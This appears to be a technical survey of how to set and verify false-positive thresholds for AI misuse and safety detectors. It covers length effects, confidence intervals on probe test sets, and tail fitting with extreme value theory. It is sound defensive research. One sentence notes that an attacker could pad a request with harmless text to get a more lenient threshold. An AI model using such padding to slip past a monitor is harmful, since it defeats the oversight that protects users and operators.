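A detector that averages token scores over a whole text can instead flag too many short texts if its threshold was set on long ones, because averages vary more in short texts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies such detectors for AI-generated text. For one of them, Binoculars, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 29.4% of those with a length of 10. Operators should therefore check the shortest requests if their detector averages scores, and the longest if it uses the maximum.

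Detectors that check a reply as the model writes it have many chances to raise a false alarm. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector and an existing one, Kelp, on replies from three language models and two datasets. Among the model Qwen's safe replies to WildGuard prompts, Kelp flagged 2.6% when it judged completed replies and 7.5% when crossing the threshold at any token counted as a flag. The second rate was higher in all six combinations of model and dataset.

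TRACE adds up risk with the same formula as above, except that it learns a separate probability qᵢ for each token:

risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

This risk can only rise as a reply gets longer. Training can counteract this by pushing qᵢ towards zero on safe text, and TRACE usually had fewer false positives than Kelp. Still, on the S-Eval dataset, both detectors produced most of their false positives on the longest fifth of safe replies. Long safe replies may also differ in subject, so length may not be the whole cause.

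One remedy is to raise the threshold for longer requests. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman et al., 2026) concludes that its detector of instructions hidden in documents needs thresholds that depend on length. For a misuse detector, each range of lengths then needs its own calibration set of about 30,000 benign requests at a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. An attacker could also pad a request with harmless text to get a more lenient threshold.

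Testers have to vary length separately from content to find out whether length itself causes the errors. *LongGuard* (2026) does this for harmful requests of up to 32,768 words. One test surrounds a harmful passage with Wikipedia text, which dilutes it and makes the request longer. Another repeats the passage until it fills the request, which adds length without dilution. Testers could repeat benign requests in the same way.

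The Wikipedia text would be a poor choice for measuring false positives, however, because *LongGuard* removes every chunk that any of a set of detectors marks as unsafe. This filtering removes the harmless chunks most likely to cause a false alarm in a long request. As far as the paper describes, the repositories in the Gemini test did not go through such a filter, so they are a more realistic source of false positives.

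### What 812, 149 and 61 requests can resolve

The sizes of the two hard-negative sets can be worked out from the printed percentages, because each percentage must be a whole number of requests divided by the size of the set. For short hard negatives, 6.71% is 10/149, 4.70% is 7/149 and 25.50% is 38/149. The rates for every probe and prompted model in the main results fit a set of 149, except for the attention probe with long training, whose 7.04% looks like 10/142. That probe's 1.17% on long ordinary requests doesn't match a whole number out of 812 either, so the authors may have tested it on slightly different data.

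The false-positive rates on multi-turn hard negatives are all consistent with a set of 61 conversations. The paper's appendix doesn't list this set separately, but it gives a total of 320 multi-turn test conversations. The percentages of missed multi-turn attacks are consistent with 259 conversations, which together with the 61 hard negatives make exactly 320. For short cybersecurity prompts, the appendix lists 918 test prompts, but the percentages imply 149 hard negatives and 431 attacks, which leaves 338 prompts unexplained.

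These sizes give the following 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the preferred probe:

| Test set | Flags | Observed rate | 95% interval | Smallest nonzero rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary | about 232 of 33,132 | 0.7% | 0.61% to 0.80% | 0.003% |
| Long ordinary | 10 of 812 | 1.23% | 0.59% to 2.25% | 0.12% |
| Short hard negatives | 10 of 149 | 6.71% | 3.3% to 12.0% | 0.67% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 7 of 61 | 11.48% | 4.7% to 22.2% | 1.6% |

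The interval for the 20-head MultiMax probe's false-positive rate on long requests runs from about 79% to 85%, so length clearly has an effect. The preferred probe's interval on long requests includes its rate on short ones, so its false-positive rate might triple with length or not rise at all. The long prompts reuse queries from the short test set, so counting how often the two versions of a query got different decisions would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report that count.

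Differences between probes on hard negatives may also be due to chance. The preferred probe flagged 7 of the 61 multi-turn conversations, and plain attention flagged 2. Even if those 2 were among the 7, so that all five disagreements went the same way, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06.

The paper's error bars for probes treat the test sets as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty in the table above. The paper trains each probe from 100 random starting points and keeps the version with the lowest validation error. The error bars estimate how much the weighted test error would change with another 100 starting points. For a prompted Gemini model, the error bars cover the limited test data but no variation from training. Both kinds describe the weighted error, not the false-positive rate on any one set, and the main table of results has no error bars.

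Kramár and colleagues were comparing probe designs and do not claim to have measured a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Their conclusion that plain attention misses most long attacks does not require that precision. The lowest rate they report on short ordinary requests is 0.04%, or about 13 flags in 33,132, from a probe tuned with the smaller weight on missed attacks. The interval for that rate, 0.02% to 0.07%, excludes 0.01%.

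The short set is just large enough to show a rate below 0.01% if a detector flags none of its requests. The long set is far too small. Plain attention's "0.0%" there means it flagged none of the 812 prompts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.45%, or 45 times the 0.01% target.

Enlarging the long set would take a lot of computation. The 812 prompts already contain over 700 million tokens, and the researchers had to spread the evaluation across many machines. A set of 30,000 such prompts, the minimum for showing a rate below 0.01%, would contain about 27 billion tokens. The prompts may also not be fully independent, because the researchers had Gemini recall GitHub repositories related to each query, and popular repositories could easily appear in many prompts.

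## A threshold beyond the largest observed score: extrapolating with extreme value theory

An operator with fewer than about 30,000 benign requests cannot set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence from the ranks of the requests' scores alone. The alternative is to assume that the top of the score distribution has a particular mathematical form, fit that form to the highest scores, and extrapolate to rates too low to measure by counting false positives. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect one family of forms. The resulting estimate can be more precise than one based on counting, but only if the assumption holds, and a small sample cannot confirm that it does.

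### Error rates below one in the sample size

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) sets thresholds for error rates below 1/n, where n is the number of cases available for setting the threshold. It controls false negatives, and its main motivation is medical. In one dataset, a classifier uses preliminary measurements to decide which patients can skip a biopsy. Clearing a patient who has an aggressive cancer could be fatal, so the threshold has to lie beyond the scores of nearly every patient with cancer, even though there is data on only a few.

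Swapping the classes turns this into the false-positive problem:

| | Cancer screening | Misuse detection |
|---|---|---|
| Group to protect | Patients with cancer | Benign requests |
| Error to keep rare | Clearing one of these patients | Flagging one of these requests |
| Benefit to maximise | Healthy patients cleared | Misuse flagged |

The mathematics is the same for both. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) applied extreme value theory directly to false positives. Early in an epidemic, few people are infected, so an antibody test needs a very low false-positive rate, but its developers have few samples of known status.

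The most cautious threshold an operator can set from the ranks of benign scores is the highest score. With 1,000 benign requests, that threshold has only about a 10% chance of keeping the true false-positive rate within 0.01%. For a better chance, the operator has to set the threshold above the highest score and needs a basis for choosing how far above.

### The generalized Pareto tail

The exceedance of a score above a high level u is the amount by which it passes u. By the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, the distribution of exceedances approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises towards the top of the range, for most of the continuous distributions in common use. This resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages from very different distributions become approximately normal.

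The generalized Pareto distribution has a shape x and a scale b. If a score is above u, the probability that it passes u by more than y is

(1 + xy/b)^(−1/x).

Multiplying by z, the share of all scores above u, gives the tail estimate

P(S > s) = z(1 + x(s − u)/b)^(−1/x).

When the shape is 0, the formula becomes z e^(−(s − u)/b).

The shape determines how fast the tail thins out. With u at the top 1% of scores and a scale of 1, three shapes give these thresholds:

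| Shape (x) | Type of tail | Threshold for 0.01% | Threshold for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Bounded (no score above u + 5) | u + 3.0 | u + 3.7 |
| 0 | Exponential | u + 4.6 | u + 6.9 |
| 0.2 | Heavier than exponential | u + 7.6 | u + 14.9 |

With an exponential tail, each 2.3-unit increase in the threshold cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of ten. With a shape parameter of 0.2, the last tenfold reduction requires an increase of more than 7 units. An operator who assumes an exponential tail when the true shape parameter is 0.2 will set the threshold far too low.

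The theorem guarantees only that the largest gap between the true and fitted probabilities shrinks to zero as u rises. A gap that is small in absolute terms can still be large compared with a tiny rate. If 1% of benign scores exceed u, a false-positive rate of 0.01% corresponds to 1% of the exceedances. If the fitted probability is off by half a percentage point, the true rate is 0.005% or 0.015%. A rate of 0.001% corresponds to 0.1% of the exceedances, so the same gap could make the true rate six times the target.

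The theorem also requires the rescaled maximum of a large sample to have a limiting distribution. Scores that take only a few values often violate this condition, and Gruffaz and colleagues warn that their method is poorly suited to discrete data. The method would not suit a language model that writes its score as one of 11 round numbers.

### Fitting the tail

The standard procedure for a misuse detector has seven steps:

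1. Score n benign requests with the finished detector.
2. Choose a level u that k of the scores exceed, and set z to k/n.
3. Subtract u from those k scores to get the exceedances y₁ to yₖ.
4. Find the x and b that make these exceedances most likely, by maximising −k ln b − (1 + 1/x) Σ ln(1 + xyᵢ/b). If x is fixed at 0, the best b is just the mean exceedance.
5. Check the fit and try other levels, because a fit can fail badly, as the next section shows.
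6. Solve the tail formula for the threshold at the target rate p, which gives τ = u + (b/x)[(z/p)ˣ − 1], or τ = u + b ln(z/p) if x is 0.
7. Work out how far the true rate at τ could be from p.

The first step should use the score before the detector squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Squeezing keeps the requests in the same order but changes the shape of the tail. If the unsqueezed scores have an exponential tail with a scale of 1, the usual logistic function makes them almost uniform near 1, which is a bounded tail with a shape of −1. The usual standard errors for x and b don't hold for that tail, because they require a shape above −0.5.

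### An example with 20,000 benign scores

Suppose an operator has 20,000 benign scores, sets u so that 200 of them exceed it, and fits a shape of 0 and a scale of 1. The threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01% is then

τ = u + ln(0.01/0.0001) = u + 4.6.

We would expect two of the 20,000 scores to be above the threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate, so that threshold is probably still below the largest observed score. The threshold for 0.001% is u + 6.9. If the fit is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 scores is that high.

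The delta method shows how errors in z, x and b affect the estimated rate. It treats the logarithm of the rate as a straight-line function of small errors in the parameters. Write y for the threshold's distance above u. Near a shape of 0 and a scale of 1, a small error ε in the shape changes the logarithm of the rate by εy²/2, and the same error in the scale changes it by εy. The maximum-likelihood estimates of shape and scale have variances of 1/k and 2/k and a covariance of −1/k. Adding the uncertainty in z gives

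variance of ln(rate) ≈ (1/k)(1 − z + 2y² − y³ + y⁴/4).

With k at 200 and y at 4.6, the variance is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.54. The 95% range therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.54), or about 2.9, either way. At 0.001% the factor grows to about 13:

| Target rate | Range with fitted shape | Range if the shape is known to be 0 | Range from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0035% to 0.029% | 0.0052% to 0.019% | 0.0012% to 0.036% (two false positives) |
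| 0.001% | 0.00008% to 0.013% | 0.0004% to 0.0026% | 0% to 0.018% (none) |

The first two ranges assume that the exceedances follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly and that the requests are independent. The counting range assumes only that the requests are independent.

Extrapolation helps only modestly at 0.01%. An operator could get the same standard error of 0.54 by counting false positives among about 34,000 requests, so using the model is equivalent to having about 14,000 extra requests. If the operator knew that the shape was 0, the same 20,000 scores would give an estimate as precise as a count from about 90,000 requests. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the shape estimate, which depends on how the few highest scores happen to be spaced.

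The delta method also does not show that the true rate can fall proportionally further below the target than above it. If the scale stays at 1, the true rate at u + 4.6 is 0.023% when the true shape is 0.1 and 0.0021% when it is −0.1. Shape errors of that size are quite possible, because the standard error of the shape is 0.07.

Choosing another level u would not make the estimate much more precise. If the tail is exponential throughout, fitting the top 50 scores gives a factor of about 2.9, and fitting the top 1,000 gives 2.5. But the top 1,000 make up 5% of the sample, and the theorem's approximation is less likely to be accurate that far down. The small gain in precision is rarely worth the extra risk of a wrong model.

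An operator who has promised a false-positive rate of at most 0.01% can again add a safety margin. By the delta method, 95% confidence requires aiming for a rate of about 0.0016%, which puts the threshold at about u + 6.4. This is an advantage over the rank-based procedure, which gives no threshold with 20,000 requests. However, the higher threshold detects less misuse, and the confidence level depends on the tail model.

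### A margin above the highest score

Gruffaz and colleagues use the same theory but add a margin to the highest score of the protected group. For a misuse detector, their method would first check that misuse reaches higher scores than benign requests. It counts the misuse examples that score above every benign request and computes the chance that randomly shuffled labels would put only misuse in those top places. If the chance is 5% or more, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the detector flags nothing. With equal numbers of misuse examples and benign requests, five misuse examples above every benign request are enough to pass, because the chance is then about 3%.

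The method then takes roughly the √n highest benign scores and tests whether the shape is 0 or negative. If the test favours a negative shape, the tail has an upper end. The method estimates where it is and puts the threshold there. If the test does not reject a shape of 0, the method takes the mean exceedance b and sets

threshold = highest benign score − b ln(1 − Q).

The operator chooses Q, a number between 0 and 1. A Q of 0.1 adds a margin of only 0.1b, while 0.9 adds 2.3b and 0.95 adds 3.0b. The true false-positive rate at the highest of n benign scores averages 1/(n + 1), and in an exponential tail with a known scale the margin multiplies this by 1 − Q. The average rate is therefore

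(1 − Q)/(n + 1).

With 1,000 benign requests and a Q of 0.9, the estimated false-positive rate is about 0.01%. The true rate has about a 37% chance of exceeding that, as it does with a threshold set at the highest of 10,000 scores.

The paper's rule of thumb, Q = 1 − 1/(√n ln √n), would be a poor choice for a misuse detector. It gives about 0.95 for 100 cases, as intended, but 0.9986 for 20,000 benign requests, which would make the average false-positive rate about one in 14 million. The detector would then miss misuse that it could have caught at a false-positive rate its operator was willing to accept.

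The method assumes that the shape parameter is not positive, which rules out heavy tails. Gruffaz and colleagues justify this by arguing that a heavy tail might require so large a margin that the classifier would clear nobody. That inconvenience is not evidence that heavy tails are rare, and if benign scores have one, the threshold will be too low.

Under their main theorem, which relies on certain assumptions, the error rate falls faster than 1/n once n is large enough. With their suggested settings, 20,000 benign requests, 95% confidence, an exact generalized Pareto tail and no error in estimating it, the bound in the proof is 0.022%. The rule of three gives 0.015% for a threshold at the highest score, with no assumption about the tail. The theorem's bound drops below the rule of three's only at nearly 3 million requests. The true rate would usually be far below the theorem's bound, but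 a bound of 0.022% can't support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%. The paper describes the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

### Slow convergence in log-normal tails

The theorem also assumes that as u rises, the largest gap between the true probabilities and those given by the generalized Pareto approximation shrinks faster than the share of scores above u. Gruffaz and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for some distributions, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the score is normally distributed. They call their analysis an optimistic scenario.

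The normal and log-normal distributions both have a shape of 0 in the limit, so an exponential tail might seem safe for either. Suppose that the operator has unlimited data, sets u at the top 1%, and fits an exponential tail by its mean exceedance. The true false-positive rates would be:

| Scores | True rate when aiming for 0.01% | True rate when aiming for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.005% | 0.00015% |
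| Log-normal | 0.023% | 0.007% |

These errors come from the approximation, so more data at the same level would not reduce them. With log-normal scores, the operator would flag more than twice as many benign requests as intended at a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, and seven times as many at 0.001%.

Allowing a positive shape fixes most of this. In the top 1%, log-normal exceedances approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of about 0.2, even though the limiting shape is 0. Matching their mean and variance gives a 0.01% threshold of 40.9, compared with the correct value of 41.2. Taking logarithms of the scores first would also help, since it turns the log-normal case into the normal one without reordering the requests. But an operator with a few hundred high scores may not be able to tell which transformation is right.

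### Results on four datasets

Gruffaz and colleagues tested their method on four main datasets. One was the credit-card dataset that Berlin used, which contains 492 frauds. Another had 303,036 records of Brazilian public employees, of which 428 were corruption cases. The other two were small medical datasets, one of 858 patients screened for cervical cancer and one of 117 patients from an unnamed cancer-screening trial. They split each dataset into five parts, set thresholds on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with ten random splits.

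Of the several versions of their method, the one closest to a misuse detector applies the margin to a single score from a logistic regression. The table gives this version's average results per test part. "Missed" cases are frauds, corruption cases or diseased patients that the classifier cleared, and they correspond to false positives. "Cleared" cases are those it cleared correctly, and they correspond to misuse caught.

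| Dataset | Missed (Q = 0.1) | Missed (Q = 0.95) | Cleared (Q = 0.1) | Cleared (Q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4,919 | 4,038 |
| Corruption | 0.3 | 0.0 | 771 | 150 |
| Cervical screening | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed screening trial | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

For comparison, we can assume an exponential tail. The training data contain four times as many protected cases as the test part, so a threshold at the most extreme training score should miss about 0.25 cases per test part, whatever the size of the dataset. Setting Q to 0.1 hardly changes that number, but setting it to 0.95 should reduce it to between 0.01 and 0.03.

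The larger margin worked on the corruption data, where the classifier missed nothing in any of the ten repetitions but cleared only a fifth as many people. On the fraud data, the classifier cleared 18% fewer transactions and missed just as many frauds, an average of 0.2 per part, or one for each pass through all 492 frauds. A single very unusual fraud could explain this if it falls beyond any margin the method estimates from the others. The thresholds may also have been too tight because the researchers fitted the logistic regression to the same cases they used to set the thresholds.

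Other versions of the method set a separate threshold on each feature. The researchers ranked all methods by the number of cases cleared divided by the number missed, counting any average below 0.1 misses as 0.1. On the corruption data, a version that used the features and the logistic score ranked first. It missed 0.1 cases per part and cleared 957, while Tong and colleagues' umbrella algorithm missed 0.5 and cleared 783. On the fraud data, the logistic score with the tiny margin ranked first and the umbrella algorithm second. On cervical screening, plain thresholds at the most extreme values, with no margin, beat every version of the new method.

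These low error rates meant clearing few people in the corruption data: 957, or about 1.6% of those who could have been cleared. A misuse detector that caught only 1.6% of misuse would be of little use, however few benign requests it flagged. The share cleared depends on how well the classes separate, and it was much higher on a breast-cancer dataset where they separate well. There the logistic version with the small margin cleared 51 of about 71 healthy patients and missed 0.3 of about 42 with cancer.

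The experiments cannot show that the method reaches rates far below 1/n, because they repeatedly test it on the same few hundred protected cases. One miss in 492 frauds is compatible with a true miss rate from 0.005% to 1.1%. Confirming an extrapolated false-positive rate of 0.01% would take at least 30,000 new benign requests, and an operator who had that many could have set the threshold by rank instead.

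Simulations avoid this limit because the true rate is known. Gruffaz and colleagues drew samples of 25, 100 and 500 from an exponential distribution and an almost identical one, 10,000 times each. With Q at 0.9 or more, the error rate stayed within 1/(n ln n), which is 0.03% for a sample of 500. With uniformly distributed scores, the exponential margin put every threshold above the highest possible value, so there were no errors. None of the three distributions has a heavy or log-normal tail, so the simulations leave out the cases where the method is most likely to set a threshold too low.

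The paper acknowledges that the method is also sensitive to mislabelled data, because it starts from the highest score. One misuse request left in the benign set by mistake could raise the threshold by several units and let much of the real misuse through. In the paper's tests, starting from a lower-ranked score instead raised the error rate on clean data.

### Earlier uses in anomaly detection

Researchers on anomaly detection, the search for unusual events in data, had used these methods for years. In 2017, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, proposed a way to set thresholds automatically on a stream of measurements. Its main setting, the risk, controls the number of false positives. The approach makes no assumption about the bulk of the data, but it does require the tail to be close to its generalized Pareto limit, although the paper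 describes it as making no assumption about the distribution. Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory*, add that such methods typically assume the distribution of non-anomalous data has a single peak. Benign traffic made up of several types of request may not meet that assumption.

An earlier study of railway inspection shows that thresholds can become erratic when they are fitted to very few exceedances. In *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection*, Gibert, Patel and Chellappa (2015) looked for missing and broken rail fasteners in 813,148 images. Lighting and clutter change along the track, so they wanted a threshold that adapts to a window of about 100 neighbouring images. The top 5% of such a window is only about five exceedances. They report that when they fitted both shape and scale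 to so few, a fixed threshold did better.

Gibert and colleagues fixed the shape at 0 and estimated the scale by combining the handful of exceedances in each window with a prior estimate from other images, which they weighted as if it came from about 500 exceedances. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of defective fasteners detected rose from 95.40% to 99.26%. An operator could do something similar for a new version of a misuse detector, using scores from earlier versions to estimate the scale. But as the log-normal example shows, fixing the shape at 0 can give a false-positive rate well above the target. An operator with little benign data also could not count false alarms at 0.1%, which Gibert and colleagues had enough images to do.

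Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, used the method in a system that watches for changes in a data stream. The system scores each observation by how unlikely it is under a model of normal data. Asadi notes that extreme value theory can in principle set thresholds for false-alarm rates below 1/n, but tested it only at 1% and 0.1%. These are four of the seven datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Achieved rate at a 1% target | Achieved rate at a 0.1% target |
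|---|---|---|---|
| Web connections | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

The smallest training sets had about 3,000 normal cases, so about three scores would lie above a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate. Even without extrapolating past the data, the achieved rate ranged from 0.1 to 12 times the target. Asadi attributes the overshoot on the last two datasets to the difficulty of modelling data with many features. He also fitted the tail to the scores of the cases the model had trained on, which tends to make a threshold too low and probably contributed to the overshoot.

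## Toxicity scores of four language models: how a tail fit goes wrong

An extrapolated threshold depends heavily on the shape parameter, which operators must estimate from a few of the highest scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, describes three ways to get the shape wrong when fitting the scores of a real classifier. In one case, the fit passed the standard test.

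Zhou studied the toxicity of language models' output, not misuse detectors. Four open models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B) each completed 30,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and a classifier called Detoxify gave every completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou asked whether two models could have the same average score, and the same average among their worst tenth of completions, but tails of different shapes. The study doesn't separate harmless completions from toxic ones, so it contains no false-positive rate. The "false positives" in its subtitle are spurious findings about the models.

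An operator who extrapolates a threshold can still make these mistakes, because they fit the same generalized Pareto distribution to the same kind of classifier score. The study's shape values don't carry over, since benign requests to a misuse detector could have a quite different tail. Zhou also pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, sample size and checks before the main run.

### What a wrong shape does to the false-positive rate

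Take again the operator with 20,000 benign scores, 200 of them above the 99th percentile u, and a fitted shape of 0 and scale of 1. With 200 exceedances, the 95% range for the shape is about −0.14 to 0.14. If the scale is right but the shape is wrong, the true false-positive rates are:

| True shape | Threshold at u + 4.6 (target 0.01%) | Threshold at u + 6.9 (target 0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 0.0006% | practically zero |
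| −0.05 | 0.005% | 0.0002% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 0.016% | 0.0026% |
| 0.14 | 0.029% | 0.008% |

With a shape of 0.14, for example, the calculation is 1% × (1 + 0.14 × 4.6)^(−1/0.14) = 0.029%. An operator who had promised 100 false positives per million requests would get about 290.

Holding the scale fixed exaggerates the error somewhat, because a sample that makes the fitted shape too low usually makes the fitted scale too high, and the two errors partly cancel. With this cancellation included, true shapes of −0.14 and 0.14 would give rates of roughly 0.003% and 0.02% at the first threshold.

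Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, show the same cancellation in rainfall records from Padua. Different procedures for choosing the level u, which they call the "threshold", gave shape estimates between 0.07 and 0.24, but the estimated 100-year rainfall varied only from 108 to 125 mm. They therefore advise against judging a method by how well it estimates the shape. This only partly reassures an operator, because a small error in a detector's threshold can cause a large error in its false-positive rate. In an exponential tail, setting the threshold half a scale unit too low raises the false-positive rate by 65%.

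### A difference that vanished with more data

In a pilot, Zhou tested whether adding random noise to the numbers that represent Qwen's input text changes the tail of its toxicity scores. With 2,000 prompts at each of four noise levels, the top 5% of scores gave only 100 exceedances per level. The fitted shape was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise. This difference of 0.28 exceeded the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest difference worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

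Chance easily explains the pilot result. The standard error of a shape x fitted to k exceedances is about (1 + x)/√k, so the difference between the two pilot shapes had a standard error of 0.26. If the noise had no effect, a difference of 0.28 or more would appear in over a quarter of such pilots. The 95% intervals for the two shapes also overlapped widely (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33).

Zhou's protocol requires at least 500 exceedances, which rules out the pilot in advance. It also gives a formula for the number of exceedances needed in each group to detect a difference D between two shapes. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, D has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is (1 + x)√(2/k), which gives

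k ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + x)² / D².

For shapes near 0:

| Difference to detect (D) | Exceedances per group (k) | Prompts per group, using the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers are minimums, because Zhou's rule for reporting a difference is stricter than the test behind the formula. The rule requires that the two intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.10. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per group, it detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. It detected a true difference of 0.10 in fewer than half, since the estimate is about as likely to fall below 0.10 as above it.

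The number of exceedances needed also grows with (1 + x)². With shapes near 0.9, as in the noise experiment, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances. The larger run had about 1,500, which is enough to rule out a difference of 0.28 but not one of 0.10.

An operator who sets one threshold has only one shape parameter to estimate. If it is near 0, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 exceedances. If these are the top 1% of scores, the operator needs 154,000 benign requests. This is almost as many as the 160,000 that Berlin's 16/p rule gives for a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, and with 160,000 the operator can set the threshold by rank, without a tail model.

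### What the Anderson-Darling test can detect

All four fits in the pilot passed the Anderson-Darling test, a standard check of whether data could have come from a given distribution. For exceedances, it works like this:

1. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the k exceedances.
2. For each exceedance, compute the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it, and sort these shares from z₁ to zₖ. If the fit is right, they are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.
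3. Compute A² = −k − (1/k) Σ (2i − 1)[ln zᵢ + ln(1 − zₖ₊₁₋ᵢ)], summed over i from 1 to k. It grows as the shares depart from even spacing, especially near 0 and 1.
4. Simulate many samples of k exceedances from the fitted distribution, refit each one, and compute its A². The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

Zhou accepts a fit if the p-value is above 0.05. A correct fit should therefore fail about 5% of the time.

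Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, measured how often the test rejects a wrong model. They simulated 10,000 samples from each of several distributions, including these:

| True distribution | Rejected, 100 exceedances | Rejected, 200 | Rejected, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, shape 0.25 (correct model) | 5% | 7% | 6% |
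| Log-normal | 28% | 69% | 98% |
| Equal mixture of shapes −0.25 and 0.25 | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Equal mixture of shapes 0 and 0.4 | 10% | 9% | 11% |

With 100 exceedances, as in Zhou's pilot, the test misses most of these departures. Even with 400, it hardly distinguishes the last mixture from a correct model. The mixtures matter because benign traffic contains several kinds of request, whose scores may have different tails. The log-normal figures are optimistic for an operator because Bader and colleagues tested whole log-normal samples. The top 1% of such a sample is much closer to a generalized Pareto distribution, and so harder for the test to reject.

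Even a powerful test would not have prevented the mistake in the pilot. The test checks whether the exceedances could have come from some generalized Pareto distribution, but several such distributions with very different shapes can fit a small sample about equally well.

### Scores that cannot exceed 1

In the main run, Zhou first fitted the tails to Detoxify's probabilities as they stood. The shapes suggested extremely heavy tails, and the Anderson-Darling test rejected three of the four fits. Zhou then applied the logit transform, which converts a score s between 0 and 1 into

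ln(s/(1 − s)),

and fitted the tails again:

| Model | Shape, probabilities, top 5% | p-value | Shape, logits, top 1% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The first set of shapes could not have been right, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A positive shape implies that scores have no upper limit, and a shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average. An operator who used such a fit could get a threshold that no request can reach. For example, with the level at the top 5% and a shape of 0.9, the threshold for a rate of 0.01% is 297 scale units above the level. If the scale is more than about 0.0034, that threshold is above 1 and the detector never flags anything.

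The fitted shape for Mistral Nemo also changed greatly with the level, from 1.21 at the 95th percentile to −1.01 at the 99th. Zhou attributes the second value to scores piling up near the upper limit, with 14% of the exceedances above 0.9. Detoxify gave 0.9951 to a sports fan's rant, 0.9956 to a fictional threat and 0.9978 to a quoted argument. Such bunching gives a shape near −1, as it did for the squeezed scores in the previous section.

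Zhou attributes the large positive shapes to the upper limit as well, but a limit alone does not make a tail look heavy. A more likely cause is that most scores were tiny (Qwen's averaged about 0.003). The logit of a small score s is nearly ln s, so s is nearly the exponential of its logit. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale c, the chance that a score exceeds s is proportional to s^(−1/c), which is a heavy tail with shape c. The scores therefore look heavy-tailed far below 1, and the effect of the upper limit appears only as they approach 1.

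The logit transform removes both effects by undoing the squeezing. It turns the three scores above into 5.3, 5.4 and 6.1. But it requires precise scores, because a score rounded to exactly 1 has an infinite logit.

The transform accounts for only part of the improvement in the table, since Zhou also raised the level from the 95th percentile to the 99th. The plan had named the 95th as the main level. Fits to the top 1% use only about 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 the protocol requires, and a fit passes the test more easily when there are so few. The 95% interval for Qwen's shape parameter is −0.13 to 0.11. At a threshold 4.6 scale units above the 99th percentile, that range corresponds to false-positive rates from about 0.0008% to 0.024%.

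### Other scales, other shapes

Zhou does not claim that the logit is the best scale. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, show how much the choice of scale can matter, using wave heights from the North Sea. They fitted weekly maxima with a related extreme-value distribution that has the same shape parameter. The heights gave a shape of −0.12, which implies that wave height has an upper limit. The squared heights, which are proportional to the force on an offshore structure, gave 0.11, which implies no limit. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.66 metres using heights and 16.27 metres using squared heights.

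A change of scale can also help. If benign scores are normally distributed, an exponential fit to the top 1% that aims for a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces about 0.005% (see the previous section). Squaring the scores first brings the rate to about 0.011%. But an operator with a few hundred high scores can't be sure that squaring is right. Wadsworth and colleagues estimate what power to raise the data to, along with the other parameters, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the final interval. Their method works only if all the values are above zero.

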